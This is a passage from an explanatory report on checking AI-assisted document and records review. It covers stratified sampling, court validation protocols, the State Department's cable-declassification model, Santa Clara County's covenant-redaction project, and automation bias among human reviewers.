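Reading 2,000 records to find 8 is discouraging. The office usually knows where errors are more likely, so it can divide the population into groups, called strata, and sample each one separately. Here it might read 1,000 of the 5,000 unflagged records that scored just below the model's cut-off and 1,000 of the 90,000 that scored lower.

Suppose reviewers find 50 sensitive records among the 1,000 sampled near the cut-off and 2 among the 1,000 lower-scoring ones. Each sampled record near the cut-off stands for 5 records, and each lower-scoring one stands for 90, so the weighted estimate is (50 × 5) + (2 × 90), or 430 missed records. If the office instead treated all 2,000 as one random sample, it would get an elusion rate of 52 out of 2,000, or 2.6%, and estimate about 2,470 missed records, nearly six times as many. That estimate is too high because records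 near the cut-off had a much higher chance of selection.

This estimate is about as uncertain as the one from an even draw of 2,000, because each sensitive record found in the larger group raises it by 90. But reviewers find 52 sensitive records instead of 8, and can withhold them. If the office cared more about a precise estimate, it would do better to read about 1,500 records from the large group and 500 from the small one, which would narrow the range by roughly a fifth. A record in the small group would still be several times as likely to be read as one in the large group. Either way, the office has to record how many records it drew from each group and how large each group was, or nobody can work out the rate afterwards.

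### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The most influential design for such a check comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case against chicken producers. The Northern District of Illinois ordered a stratified sample that covered the human reviewers' decisions as well as the software's. Maura Grossman, the special master in the case, co-wrote the comparison of manual and assisted review described earlier.

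Once a party believes it has found substantially all the documents it must produce, it divides the collection by what happened to each document and draws 3,000 at random.

| Group | Sample if software was used | Sample if people read everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents that the review coded as responsive | 500 | 500 |
| Documents that a person coded as non-responsive | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents that the software kept from human review | 2,000 | none |

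The party mixes all 3,000 documents and removes any sign of which group each came from or how anyone coded it. A lawyer who knows the case then codes the whole set. The lawyer may have worked on the original review but must not see the earlier decisions. A checker who knows that a document came from the discarded pile expects it to be irrelevant, and may also prefer not to find that colleagues were wrong.

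After the coding, the party restores the group labels and scales up each result. If the lawyer finds 450 responsive documents among the 500 coded as responsive, the party counts 90% of that group as correctly found. It estimates in the same way how many responsive documents people wrongly rejected and how many the software wrongly excluded, then divides the number correctly found by the sum of all three. The other side and the special master receive the estimate, the coding table and any missed documents that are not privileged.

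The order treats a recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but neither necessary nor sufficient for one. It also considers whether the missed documents are important and new or just duplicates. If a substantial number of important documents remain, the party has to continue the review and repeat the validation as warranted. The protocol assumes that the keyword searches and other cuts made beforehand left a complete collection, so the check does not cover those steps.

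In records review, the same design would measure both kinds of wrong decision. Suppose that reviewers in the running example withheld 1,600 of the 5,000 flagged records and cleared the other 3,400. A blind expert agrees with 450 of 500 sampled withholdings, finds 25 sensitive records in 500 cleared ones, and finds 8 in 2,000 unflagged ones. The office would estimate that it had correctly withheld 1,440 records, wrongly withheld 160, wrongly cleared 170, and missed 380 that the software did not flag. Recall is then 1,440 out of 1,990, or 72%, compared with the 81% estimated from the sample of unflagged records alone. That sample would also not have revealed the 160 wrongful withholdings. An irrelevant document produced in a lawsuit is mostly a nuisance, but a wrongful withholding denies requesters the records they asked for.

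Forrest's ACEDS article cites evidence that sampling only the discarded pile greatly overstates recall in real reviews. Its own hypothetical, in which recall falls from 76% to 37%, makes the extreme assumption that reviewers wrongly rejected 40% of the documents they coded as non-responsive. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter checks, but he cites a 2024 study by O'Halloran and colleagues, including Grossman and Cormack, that compared this method with stratified sampling on a subset of 169,000 documents from a real review. In five of the study's comparisons, sampling only the discarded pile overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In one of these, it put recall at 91%, compared with 55% from the stratified sample.

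Forrest also quotes a June 2026 working paper by Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues for the law firm Redgrave. In that paper, software that learned from contract reviewers' coding scored 100% recall on a sample of the documents it had discarded. An expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection blind put the same workflow's recall at 64%. Both numbers can be right because the reviewers had seen the missing documents and coded them as non-responsive, and the software then learned from those mistakes.

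The Broiler Chicken court applied its protocol to manual review as well. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* criticizes vendors and commentators for wanting to validate only the software and exempt the keyword searches and manual reading that people have always trusted. An agency that samples its AI's decisions but never its staff's can't tell which makes more mistakes.

A careless check can make a review look better than it is. In the running example, a checker who knew that the 2,000 records had been set aside as harmless might overlook half of the sensitive ones and find 4 instead of 8. The office would then estimate 190 missed records and a recall of 89%. An overcautious check can make the review look much worse, because almost all the sampled records are ordinary. If the checker found all 8 but also marked 1% of the ordinary records as sensitive, the count would be about 28, and estimated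 recall would fall to about 55%. Blinding addresses the checker's expectations, but not overcautious marking or legal disagreements like the one between Baron and his colleague. A second expert could reread the records that the first one marked, along with a few of those the first one passed.

### What courts ask of generative AI review

Courts have no settled standard for validating generative AI review, and decisions from 2025 and 2026 differ. In April 2025, the judge in the *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected a company's plan to validate its review software with only a sample of the discarded documents and ordered the Broiler Chicken method, according to the ACEDS article. That case concerned older software that learns from examples.

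In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, LinkedIn used aiR for Review, the Relativity product that the Redgrave paper compared with software that learns from reviewers' coding. LinkedIn ran 25 keyword searches, gave the results to the tool and let it make the final decisions on responsiveness. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the estimated elusion rate, the error rate and the number of people doing the checking. The judge refused the request, according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026). She treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review, whose use LinkedIn had disclosed as the parties' earlier agreement required, and found that the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency.

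That reasoning creates a difficulty for the plaintiffs, because the numbers they asked for are the most likely evidence of a deficiency. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the order does not bind other courts. Two days later, in a separate case, another judge of the same court gave the requesting party more. The Federal Trade Commission had asked Uber to raise the recall target for its review software from 75% to 85% and to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample* (2026), the judge denied the higher target but granted the sample, which gives the commission a chance to find reviewers' mistakes in the documents used to train the software.

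The Cerebras parties agreed to far more than any court has imposed. Besides the validation figures, each side must disclose its prompts (the written instructions to the model) and send any change within three business days. People must confirm every decision that a document is privileged and check for hallucinations (content the model has made up). Notice of prompt changes matters for sampling because a sample measures only the prompt and model version that produced its decisions. A change to either requires a new sample. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes from the two cases that lawyers who want validation figures must negotiate for them at the start.

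Professional advice is more uniform. Berman and colleagues recommend that lawyers review representative samples, measure the elusion rate and precision, and revise the prompt if needed. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law-journal guide by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, advises deciding before the review starts what counts as complete, testing early, and drawing one sample across the whole collection when a review combines several methods. It rejects a fixed recall target. Three of the guide's five authors work for Relativity, so they have a stake in courts accepting AI review, but their advice to sample the whole collection is stricter than what many parties do.

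Neil Cameron (2026) argues in *Comment* that statistics of this kind are not enough. He was objecting to a mock hearing at the Legalweek conference, where the judge accepted generative AI review because of its recall and precision. He is partly right, because a recall figure means little without information about the sample behind it, as the 100% and 64% in the Redgrave paper show. But that doesn't make validation the wrong basis for accepting a review, since a blind sample of the whole collection measures any method equally well.

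A FOIA requester normally has no chance to negotiate such a protocol, so they depend on what the agency chooses to measure and publish, such as the State Department's quality-control samples.

### What the sample leaves in place

When the office finds 8 sensitive records in its sample of 2,000, it can withhold those 8. It estimates that about 372 others are among the 93,000 records nobody read, but the sample doesn't identify them. If the office publishes the unread records anyway, it does so knowing that roughly that many are sensitive.

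To correct the errors, the office has to go back to the records. With the stratified sample, it would know that about 250 of its estimated 430 missed records are among the 5,000 that scored just below the cut-off. A sensible next step would be to have people read the remaining 4,000 of those, which would leave perhaps 180 missed records among the lower-scoring ones. The 2 missed records found in that lower group might also share a feature that staff could search for, such as a form that the scanner garbled. The office would then need a fresh random sample to measure the result, because it would have used the old one to decide what to fix.

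The timing of the check matters more for wrongful release than for wrongful withholding. If an audit finds six months later that an agency wrongly withheld 160 records, the agency can still release them. If the audit finds 380 sensitive records on a public website, it is too late for anyone whose address has already been copied. To protect people from wrongful release, an agency therefore has to check a sample from each batch before publishing it. A good result for one batch of routine correspondence is weak evidence about the next batch if the next one comes from a different office.

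## Sending only some records to a person

A random sample doesn't identify the remaining errors, so an agency that can't read every record does better if people read the ones the model is most likely to have gotten wrong. Agencies usually choose these by the model's score for each record, which runs from 0 to 1. A confidence threshold is the score above or below which the agency accepts the model's decision without anyone reading the record.

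### What a threshold costs

In the invented collection of 100,000 records, the model flagged 5,000 as sensitive. Suppose these were the records that scored 0.10 or more, and that the scores were distributed as follows.

| Score | Records | Sensitive | Share sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 or more | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 4,400 | 1,030 | 23% |
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 5,000 | 240 | 4.8% |
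| 0.005 to 0.02 | 20,000 | 120 | 0.6% |
| Below 0.005 | 70,000 | 40 | 0.06% |

This model is calibrated, which means that its scores work as probabilities. Of the records that score about 0.05, about 5% are sensitive.

Suppose the upper threshold is 0.90, a record takes three minutes to read, and reviewers never miss anything. The options for the lower threshold are then as follows.

| Lower threshold | Records read | Hours | Sensitive records released unread |
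| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 4,400 | 220 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 9,400 | 470 | 160 |
| 0.005 | 29,400 | 1,470 | 40 |
| None | 99,400 | 4,970 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 takes 250 more hours and prevents 240 wrongful releases, about one an hour. Lowering it further to 0.005 takes more than eight hours for each additional release prevented, and reading all the remaining records takes nearly 90. If the model is calibrated and the threshold is 0.01, a record right at the threshold has a 1% chance of being sensitive, so reviewers have to read about 100 such records to find a sensitive one, which takes five hours. An agency that picks a threshold is therefore deciding how many hours it will spend to prevent one more wrongful release, whether or not it means to.

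The upper threshold is much easier to choose. The 600 records that the agency withholds unread include 30 harmless ones, and reading all 600 would take 30 hours. When few records are sensitive, the software marks few for withholding, so an agency has little excuse for not having a person check them.

All of this depends on the scores being calibrated. A model can rank records perfectly and still give scores that are too high or too low. If every score were half what it should be, the ranking would be the same, but a threshold of 0.02 would release records with up to a 4% chance of being sensitive. An agency can check calibration by having people judge some records from each band of scores, without seeing the scores, and comparing the share they judge sensitive with the scores in that band.

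### Ranking records for checking

Thresholds treat all records between them the same way. In *Semi-Automated Text Classification for Sensitivity Identification*, Berardi, Esuli and colleagues (2015) instead ranked the records so that a reviewer who starts at the top and stops when time runs out removes as much error as possible. They ranked each record by the chance that the model's decision about it is wrong, multiplied by how much correcting the mistake would help.

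A model might release a record with a score of 0.04 and withhold another with a score of 0.80. It has a 4% chance of being wrong about the first and a 20% chance of being wrong about the second. If both mistakes are equally bad, a person should read the withheld record first. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad as a wrongful withholding, the expected gain from checking is 0.4 for the record marked for release and 0.2 for the withheld one, so the person should start with the record marked for release. To set this order, the agency has to write down how much worse it thinks one error is than the other, which it can otherwise avoid doing.

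Ranking still relies on the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. A sensitive record that the model scores at 0.003 goes to the bottom of the list, where no reviewer sees it. Only a random sample would show how many such records there are.

### The State Department's cables

The best-documented use of thresholds in government is the State Department's review of diplomatic cables due for automatic declassification after 25 years. Cables are the formal messages between Washington and its overseas posts. About six reviewers worked on them all year, starting with those most likely to need protection, and in most years couldn't read them all, according to *The Department of State’s pilot project approach to AI adoption*, a FedScoop article by three of the officials involved. The number due for review will rise from around 100,000 a year to more than 650,000 for cables written in 2006.

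Between October 2022 and January 2023, five data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions from 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. They ran it on 78,023 cables from 1997, which people had also reviewed. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the project, described it to a federal committee, as transcribed in the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). He said the team assumed that the old human decisions were perfect, "which is of course a risk because nothing's perfect." The first runs were only 50% or 60% accurate, and some of the odd results came from badly structured data.

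The results are on a slide in the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023).

| | Model would declassify | Model undecided | Model would keep classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cables | 48,707 | 28,433 | 883 |
| Matched the reviewers' decision | 48,361 | | 719 |
| Conflicted with it | 346 | | 164 |
| Error rate | 0.71% | | 18.57% |

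The model made no decision on cables that scored between 0.01 and 0.90, and those went to people. Some accounts, such as Information Today's *The Impact of AI on Public Records Requests* (2024), put the lower threshold at 0.1. That number comes from another slide, which uses round figures to explain the method, and is ten times the threshold the department used in the test.

The slide also shows that the model was overconfident when it scored cables above 0.90. If its scores were calibrated probabilities, at least 90% of those cables should have been exempt, but reviewers had exempted only 81% of them.

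Among the decisions the model made itself, errors towards release outnumbered errors towards secrecy by about two to one. It would have released 346 cables that reviewers had kept classified, and kept 164 that reviewers had released. Jeffery Charlston, who runs the review programme, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that the software was overprotective by design. It was cautious in passing more than a third of the cables to people. Its error rates also make it look overprotective, because it was wrong about nearly one in five of the cables it marked to stay secret and fewer than one in a hundred of those it marked for release.

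According to the slide, 3.47% of the 78,023 cables were exempt, or about 2,700. So the model would have released 346 cables without a person reading them, about 13% of those that reviewers had kept classified. If people had then read every cable in the other two piles without error, the whole process would have agreed with the earlier review 99.6% of the time but would still have released the 346.

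Some of the 346 may not have been errors. David Kirby, who manages the department's electronic archive, told the committee that when the team showed the conflicts to reviewers, they often sided with the model over the earlier decision. He suggested that a 2% error rate might be better than people's own. That is possible, but he didn't give the number of cases in which reviewers sided with the model, and they evidently knew they were looking at conflicts between the software and a colleague. Checking the conflicts also would not reveal cables that the model and the earlier reviewer both got wrong.

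### What the agreement figures measured

The department and its officials have published several figures for how well the model agrees with people, but these figures measure different things. Stein told the committee that reviewers usually declassify 98% to 99% of what they read, so each figure should be compared with the score a model would get by declassifying everything.

| Published figure | What it measured | Score for declassifying everything |
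| --- | --- | --- |
| Around 96% | The 1997 test, as summarised aloud at the meeting | 96.5% |
| Over 97% | Match with past decisions in the pilot | 96.5% on all cables, 97.9% on those the model decided |
| 97% to 99% | Match with past decisions in the pilot, as a range | The same |
| 98.97% | The 49,590 cables from 1997 that the model decided | 97.9% |
| 99.5% | 2,037 cables from 1998 that the model declassified | About 98% |

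Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, gave the 96% figure at the meeting, and Government Executive's *State Dept. looks to AI for declassification, FOIA processing* repeated it. The only number near 96% on her slide is 96.53%, the baseline score for declassifying everything. She may have read out that number by mistake and understated the model's performance.

The officials' article in FedScoop pairs "over 97 percent" with a workload cut of over 65%, whereas the slide pairs 98.97% with a cut of 63.56%. A looser threshold would produce that pattern, since the model would decide more cables and get more of them wrong, but the article doesn't give the thresholds. Federal News Network reported that Stein also used 97% in October 2023, when he told an audience that some of the other 3% were data problems rather than review decisions. The department's annual FOIA report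 gives a range of 97% to 99%. The National Security Archive, a research group that files many requests for old cables, repeated that range in *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023).

Declassifying all 49,590 cables that the model decided would have produced 1,065 errors, all of them wrongful releases. The model made 510 errors, of which 346 were wrongful releases. It avoided about two thirds of these dangerous errors, although accuracy rose only from 97.9% to 99%.

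### The review of the 1998 cables

The department first used the model in actual reviews on 121,536 cables from 1998, according to *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a poster by the department's own analysts (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024). The model, by then trained on cables from 1995 to 1997, declassified 72,891 and kept 1,427 classified. It decided 61% of the cables with confidence and left the other 47,218 for people to review.

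Reviewers then checked some of those decisions. The poster describes this as a 2.5% random sample, and the counts suggest that people read all 1,427 cables the model had marked to stay classified and 1,587 of those it had declassified. Together these make 3,014 cables, or 2.5% of the whole collection. The reviewers agreed with 86.9% of the decisions to keep cables classified and 99.9% of the decisions to declassify, so they disagreed with at most two of the 1,587.

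The team retrained the model on the reviewers' answers and ran it again. This time it declassified 91% of the cables, kept 1% classified and was undecided on 8%. (Charlston's article puts the retraining before the 61% result, but the poster is more detailed.) The earlier check had measured a different model, and about 37,000 cables had since left the undecided pile, so the team needed a new check. Reviewers read another 2,037 declassified cables and agreed with 99.5% of the decisions. They also read 405 that the model had kept classified and agreed with only 58.1%, though the team had expected 85%.

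The poster attributes this low figure to a misreading of the declassification guidance, which the team resolved by "reinforcing policy with the reviewers". That may well be right, but reviewers who wrongly cleared cables the model had marked for protection were reading the guidance too leniently, and would probably have been just as lenient with cables the model had declassified. If the same people checked both sets of cables with the same misunderstanding, the 99.5% is too high as well. Kirby also told the committee that the model sorts the cables into its three groups before the reviewers start, so they could see its decisions, and people tend to go along with such suggestions.

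The State Department decided that 98% of the 1998 cables no longer needed to be classified. People decided about a fifth of the cables, including every one that stayed classified. The department relied on the model for the rest, clearing around 97,000 cables without a person reading them.

An agreement rate of 99.5% on 2,037 cables means that reviewers objected to 10 or 11 of them. At that rate, they would have objected to about 500 of the 97,000, though with so few objections in the sample, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 230 to 880. The department kept about 2,400 cables classified, so it may have missed roughly one in six of the cables that its own reviewers would have protected, close to the one in eight in the 1997 test. The check before retraining drew one or two objections, which implied fewer than 100 such cables among the 72,891 that the model had cleared at that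 stage. Retraining saved a great deal of reading, but errors also appear to have increased.

These estimates count a reviewer's objection as an error, and nobody has published what the disputed cables contained. The department's annual report mentions extra controls to look for highly classified or sensitive information, and Stein described a last check for private information before cables go online.

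The savings are better documented. The model cost about $400,000 to develop and train, according to Federal News Network, and the officials forecast savings of almost $8 million in labour over ten years. Stehle and colleagues put the reduction in reviewers' time at over 80% and the new annual cycle at 20 weeks instead of a full year. Charlston's estimate of over 60% is lower, at least partly because it includes the data scientists' time. The model should also be compared with the earlier process, in which reviewers often ran out of time and left some cables unread. A model that ranks every cable could well protect more secrets than six reviewers who often can't finish, but none of the published figures tests this.

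### When the records change

A threshold that works for one year's records may fail on the next because, according to Charlston, new topics come up in the cables and present-day sensitivities shift. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and a model trained on cables from 1995 to 1997 had no examples about those tests. It could give such a cable a low score because nothing in it resembles what reviewers protected before, and cables with low scores are not sent to a person. More old training data would not help with shifts in sensitivity because, as Stein told the committee, material about a country that was harmless to release one year can become sensitive overnight.

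The department's answer is to have people label a sample each year and retrain the model. That works as long as the sample includes some of the new topics, but a sample of 1,587 could easily miss a topic that appears in only a few dozen cables. Experts could also search directly for events they know to be new, and the pilot team proposed asking the department's historians which world events each year's model should cover.

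Moving to other kinds of records is a bigger change. Cables all have the same headers and format, and Stein expected the model to fail on an email with several types of attachments. The model also did poorly at spotting information that belonged to other agencies, because it had seen few examples.

Even if the error rate stays the same, the number of errors grows with the number of records. Jason Baron, who worked on the Clinton files study and sat on the committee, asked what would happen to the 20,000 mistakes that a 2% error rate would produce in a million documents, and how many would fall in the pile that people only sample. For 1997, the slide lists 346 releases in that pile that reviewers would have objected to. If the department again accepted the model's decisions on 80% of the cables and reviewers would have objected to 0.5% of those, a year with 650,000 cables would produce about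 2,600 such releases. Stein replied, "Should we just not release anything then just keep the status quo?" He is right that the status quo keeps harmless records from the public, but an agency can answer Baron's question and still release records.

Outside bodies have added little since. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the AI had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) repeats the count without any error rates, though it describes a panel that agreed the public would have to accept some errors. The department's historical advisory committee, which includes academic historians, had received regular updates on declassification. Its December 2024 minutes, in the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation* (2024), mention AI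 as a way to speed up declassification but do not assess the cable model. The committee then cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025).

### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

A California project used the same kind of threshold for a much narrower target, the racial covenants in many old property deeds. These clauses barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in 1948 and Congress outlawed them in 1968, but the words stayed in the records. In 2021 California ordered its counties to find and redact them. Santa Clara County has 24 million deeds. In a trial there, two staff members read 89,000 pages and found about 400 covenants.

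*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Stanford and Princeton worked with the county. They adapted an open language model, Mistral 7B, using deeds that people had labelled, and tested it on 739 pages it had not seen. The model found 99.4% of the covenants with no false alarms. A keyword search found 97.1% but wrongly flagged 28.9% of the pages without a covenant, partly because words like "white" also appear in surnames and street names.

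A perfect precision score on that test is weak evidence that precision would be high across the county's collection. About seven in ten test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than 2 in 1,000 deeds in the collection. Only about 220 test pages had no covenant, and finding no false alarms among them can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. At that rate, the 5.2 million pages that the team went on to process would produce about 70,000 false alarms, roughly nine for every real covenant.

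The county's test pages all dated from before the 1940s, but the collection ran to 1980. Some deeds from the 1970s contain clauses that forbid racial discrimination, which the model had never seen, and it wrongly flagged several as racial covenants. More than 90% of these mistakes had a confidence score below 75%, while no known covenant did, so the team discarded every flag below 75%, along with any flagged clause that contained the phrase "fair housing". They then checked a random sample of 200 flagged pages and found two mistakes, which puts precision on the real collection at about 99%, with a range of 96.4% to 99.7%.

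The evidence shows that the scores separated good flags from bad ones, which is enough for setting a threshold. The team calls the model well calibrated on this basis, but the evidence doesn't show that a flag scored 75% has a 75% chance of being good.

The county recorder's staff then reviewed everything the model flagged and sent the results to the county's lawyers, who by law must review each redaction. By the time of the paper, the lawyers had confirmed more than 4,500 of about 7,500 deeds. The computing cost $258 for work that would have taken one person an estimated 86,667 hours, at a minute a page. A wrongful redaction should survive only if a lawyer misses it, but nobody reads the other five million pages to look for deeds the model missed.

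The number of covenants the model missed is harder to estimate. The 99.4% comes largely from pages that a keyword search or an earlier version of the model had already picked out, so covenants with unusual wording or on badly scanned pages are probably under-represented. Surani and colleagues suspect that a small number of oddly worded ones scored below 75%. If the model had found only 90% of the covenants, about 830 deeds would remain among the millions of unflagged pages, and a random sample of 2,000 pages would have a nearly three-in-four chance of containing none of them.

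Checking these clauses was much easier than checking cables. The software highlights the clause on the image of the page, and a lawyer can see in seconds whether it bars people by race. Two lawyers will almost always agree, so when one of them rejects a flag, the model has made a mistake. When the State Department's reviewers rejected 42% of the cables that the model had marked to stay classified, the team first had to work out whether the model or the reviewers had misapplied the rules. A clause from 1925 also means the same thing regardless of later events, and one extra rule about "fair housing" could filter out a whole type of error.

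Errors in reviewing deeds also do less harm than errors in releasing cables. If the review misses a covenant, the deed keeps an unenforceable clause it has had for decades, and the county can still redact it when someone finds it. The county can reverse a mistaken redaction because it keeps the original, and the statute protects it from liability for both kinds of error. By contrast, anyone can copy a cable once it is on a public website.

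FOIA review contains both kinds of task. Stein told the committee that the technology worked well on email accounts, names and some other private data. He said his department was not ready to use it for redactions that depend on judgements, such as whether releasing officials' advice would cause foreseeable harm. An agency could reasonably set a threshold for Social Security numbers, check it against pages where nobody disputes the answer, and still have people read every passage that might be deliberative.

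## Automation bias and the errors nobody flagged

Even when people review every page, software highlights may change how they read it. A reviewer who opens a page with six highlights might check only those six, although she would have read every line of an unmarked page. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself. A reviewer who properly weighs a suggestion and wrongly agrees with it has made a mistake about the law or the facts, but she has not shown automation bias.

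### Two ways of following the software

Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A reviewer commits an error of commission when she accepts a wrong suggestion. For example, the tool marks an agency spokesman's name as private, and she approves the redaction even though the name is on every press release. She commits an error of omission when she overlooks something because the software did not flag it, such as an inspector's home address in a scanned attachment that the tool could not read.

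If a tool only marks text for redaction, errors of commission lead to wrongful withholding and errors of omission lead to wrongful release. A tool that also recommends release can cause wrongful release through errors of commission, for example when a reviewer accepts its advice to declassify a cable that names a living source.

Errors of commission are much easier to study afterwards than errors of omission. Review software can log every suggestion that a person approved or rejected, and an auditor can recheck those decisions. An address that both the AI and the reviewer missed leaves no entry in the log. The rate at which an agency's staff overrule the AI's highlights therefore doesn't measure omissions.

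The problem is older than AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) takes its theory from survey research, where clerks who check the codes that other clerks gave to people's answers have long been able to see those codes as they work. Statisticians call this dependent verification. Checkers tend to save effort, rely on rules of thumb, check trusted sources less closely and assume there is some logic behind what they are shown. All of these habits make them more likely to leave the code unchanged.

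### Other explanations for a missed address

If a reviewer releases a 40-page file with the inspector's address still visible on page 31, blaming automation bias assumes she would have found the address without the software. The error has several other possible explanations.

A reviewer who misses an address may have been tired. Fatigue should produce more misses as the day goes on, with or without the software's highlights. If she finds the address at nine in the morning with the tool on and misses it at five with the tool off, fatigue is a better explanation than automation bias. The software may even reduce her fatigue by sparing her hours of marking phone numbers.

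Anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion, affects even reviewers who check the tool's suggestions. Suppose the tool proposes redacting a whole paragraph of the inspector's advice. The reviewer reads it, sees that most of it is factual and cuts the redaction down to three sentences. Without the suggestion, she would have redacted only one. She overruled the software, but it still influenced her decision. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that anchoring gets stronger when people have less time, so offices with a backlog are likely to be more affected.

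She may also have had good reason to trust the tool. Suppose it is right on 99 of every 100 typed Social Security numbers, a reviewer glancing at the same page is right on 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the tool is right 11 times out of 12. A reviewer who defers to it will sometimes let a mistake through, but it would be odd to call that a bias. It becomes a bias when she also defers on handwritten numbers, where nobody has measured the tool, or on a number that is plainly a case reference. To tell reasonable trust from bias, an agency needs to know the tool's error rate on that kind of record.

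### Missing what is rare

People often miss things they seldom encounter, and this explanation for unflagged errors is the hardest to separate from automation bias. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, raised the problem for tasks such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms, and found that people searched much less accurately when the target was rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images, and that miss rates can be as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity can't account for all of the misses by these professionals, because tumours can be faint and smugglers try to conceal what they carry.

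The effect is stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The journal article behind these figures, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by about the same amount.

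Rarity and fatigue are separate causes of missed items. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment that kept the total number of targets constant but made one type rarer than the other. People missed more of the rarer type, which a general loss of alertness would not explain. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* adds that the classic studies of alertness used brief signals, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A page of email also stays on the screen, so a reviewer who misses an address has decided, perhaps without noticing, that she has looked long enough.

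Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport security officers, and calls it stubborn. These studies used images, though, and it is less clear how far the results apply to reading. A reviewer can look for the shape of a Social Security number, somewhat like looking for a knife on an X-ray, but has to understand a sentence to recognise an official's private advice.

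Researchers could test whether the highlights caused reviewers to miss the address in the 40-page file by giving the file to similar reviewers without the software. If they miss the address just as often, the highlights were not the cause. But the software also makes the remaining targets rarer. In the invented collection, one record in 50 is sensitive, but only about one in 240 of those the model leaves unflagged. That makes the search harder even for a reviewer who does not trust the software at all. Comparing reviewers with and without the tool would therefore combine the effects of rarity and deference. To separate them, researchers would need a third group that read only the unflagged records without knowing that software had screened them.

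### The miss rate of a reviewer and a model together

For an agency, the cause of a miss matters less than the total. A sensitive record can get past a model and a reviewer who reads everything in two ways. The model may fail to flag it and the reviewer fail to find it, or the model may flag it and the reviewer dismiss the flag. The combined miss rate is

*M* = (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) + *r* *d*

where *r* is the model's recall, *c* is the share of unflagged sensitive records that the reviewer still finds, and *d* is the share of correct flags that she wrongly dismisses.

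Suppose the reviewer finds 25% of the sensitive records the model missed and dismisses 5% of its correct flags, while a reviewer without software misses 25% of all sensitive records. These values are illustrative, and finding realistic ones would require experiments with document reviewers. For the 2,000 sensitive records, they give the following results.

| | Model recall 80% | Model recall 70% |
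| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive records the model does not flag | 400 | 600 |
| Unflagged ones the reviewer also misses | 300 | 450 |
| Sensitive records the model flags | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Correct flags the reviewer dismisses | 80 | 70 |
| Wrongful releases | 380 (19%) | 520 (26%) |

The reviewer working alone would release 500 sensitive records. She would release fewer with the stronger model and more with the weaker one, even though both models find most of the sensitive records. With these habits, using a model reduces her errors only if its recall is above about 71%.

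If the reviewer had read unflagged records as well as she reads without software, and found 75% of the sensitive ones, the pair would have missed only 9% with the stronger model and 11% with the weaker. Automation bias probably explains only part of the gap between 9% and 19%, because the records that a model misses are often difficult ones, such as bad scans or oblique references. A careful person might find only 40% of them without software. In that case, the difficulty of the records would account for the drop from 75% to 40%, and automation bias and rarity for the drop from 40% to 25%.

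The same reasoning applies to wrongful withholding. A harmless record stays closed if the reviewer approves a wrong flag or withholds a record the model passed. The model in the example wrongly flags 3,400 harmless records. If the reviewer approves three in ten of those flags, she wrongly withholds 1,020 records. If she also withholds one in 200 of the 94,600 harmless records without a flag, the total is about 1,490. An unaided reviewer who wrongly withheld 1% of all harmless records would withhold 980. On these invented figures, the stronger model reduces wrongful releases from 500 to 380 but increases wrongful withholdings by half. To avoid that increase, the reviewer would have to reject about 85% of the wrong flags.

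An agency can raise recall by flagging records with lower scores, but that makes the second problem worse. In the earlier threshold example, flagging everything scored 0.02 or above raises recall from 80% to 92%, and wrong flags from 3,400 to 8,160. If the reviewer's habits stay the same, wrongful releases fall from 380 to 212, but the wrong flags she approves rise from 1,020 to about 2,450. With fewer than one flag in five now correct, though, she might become impatient and start dismissing correct ones.

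### Checking values that an AI had extracted

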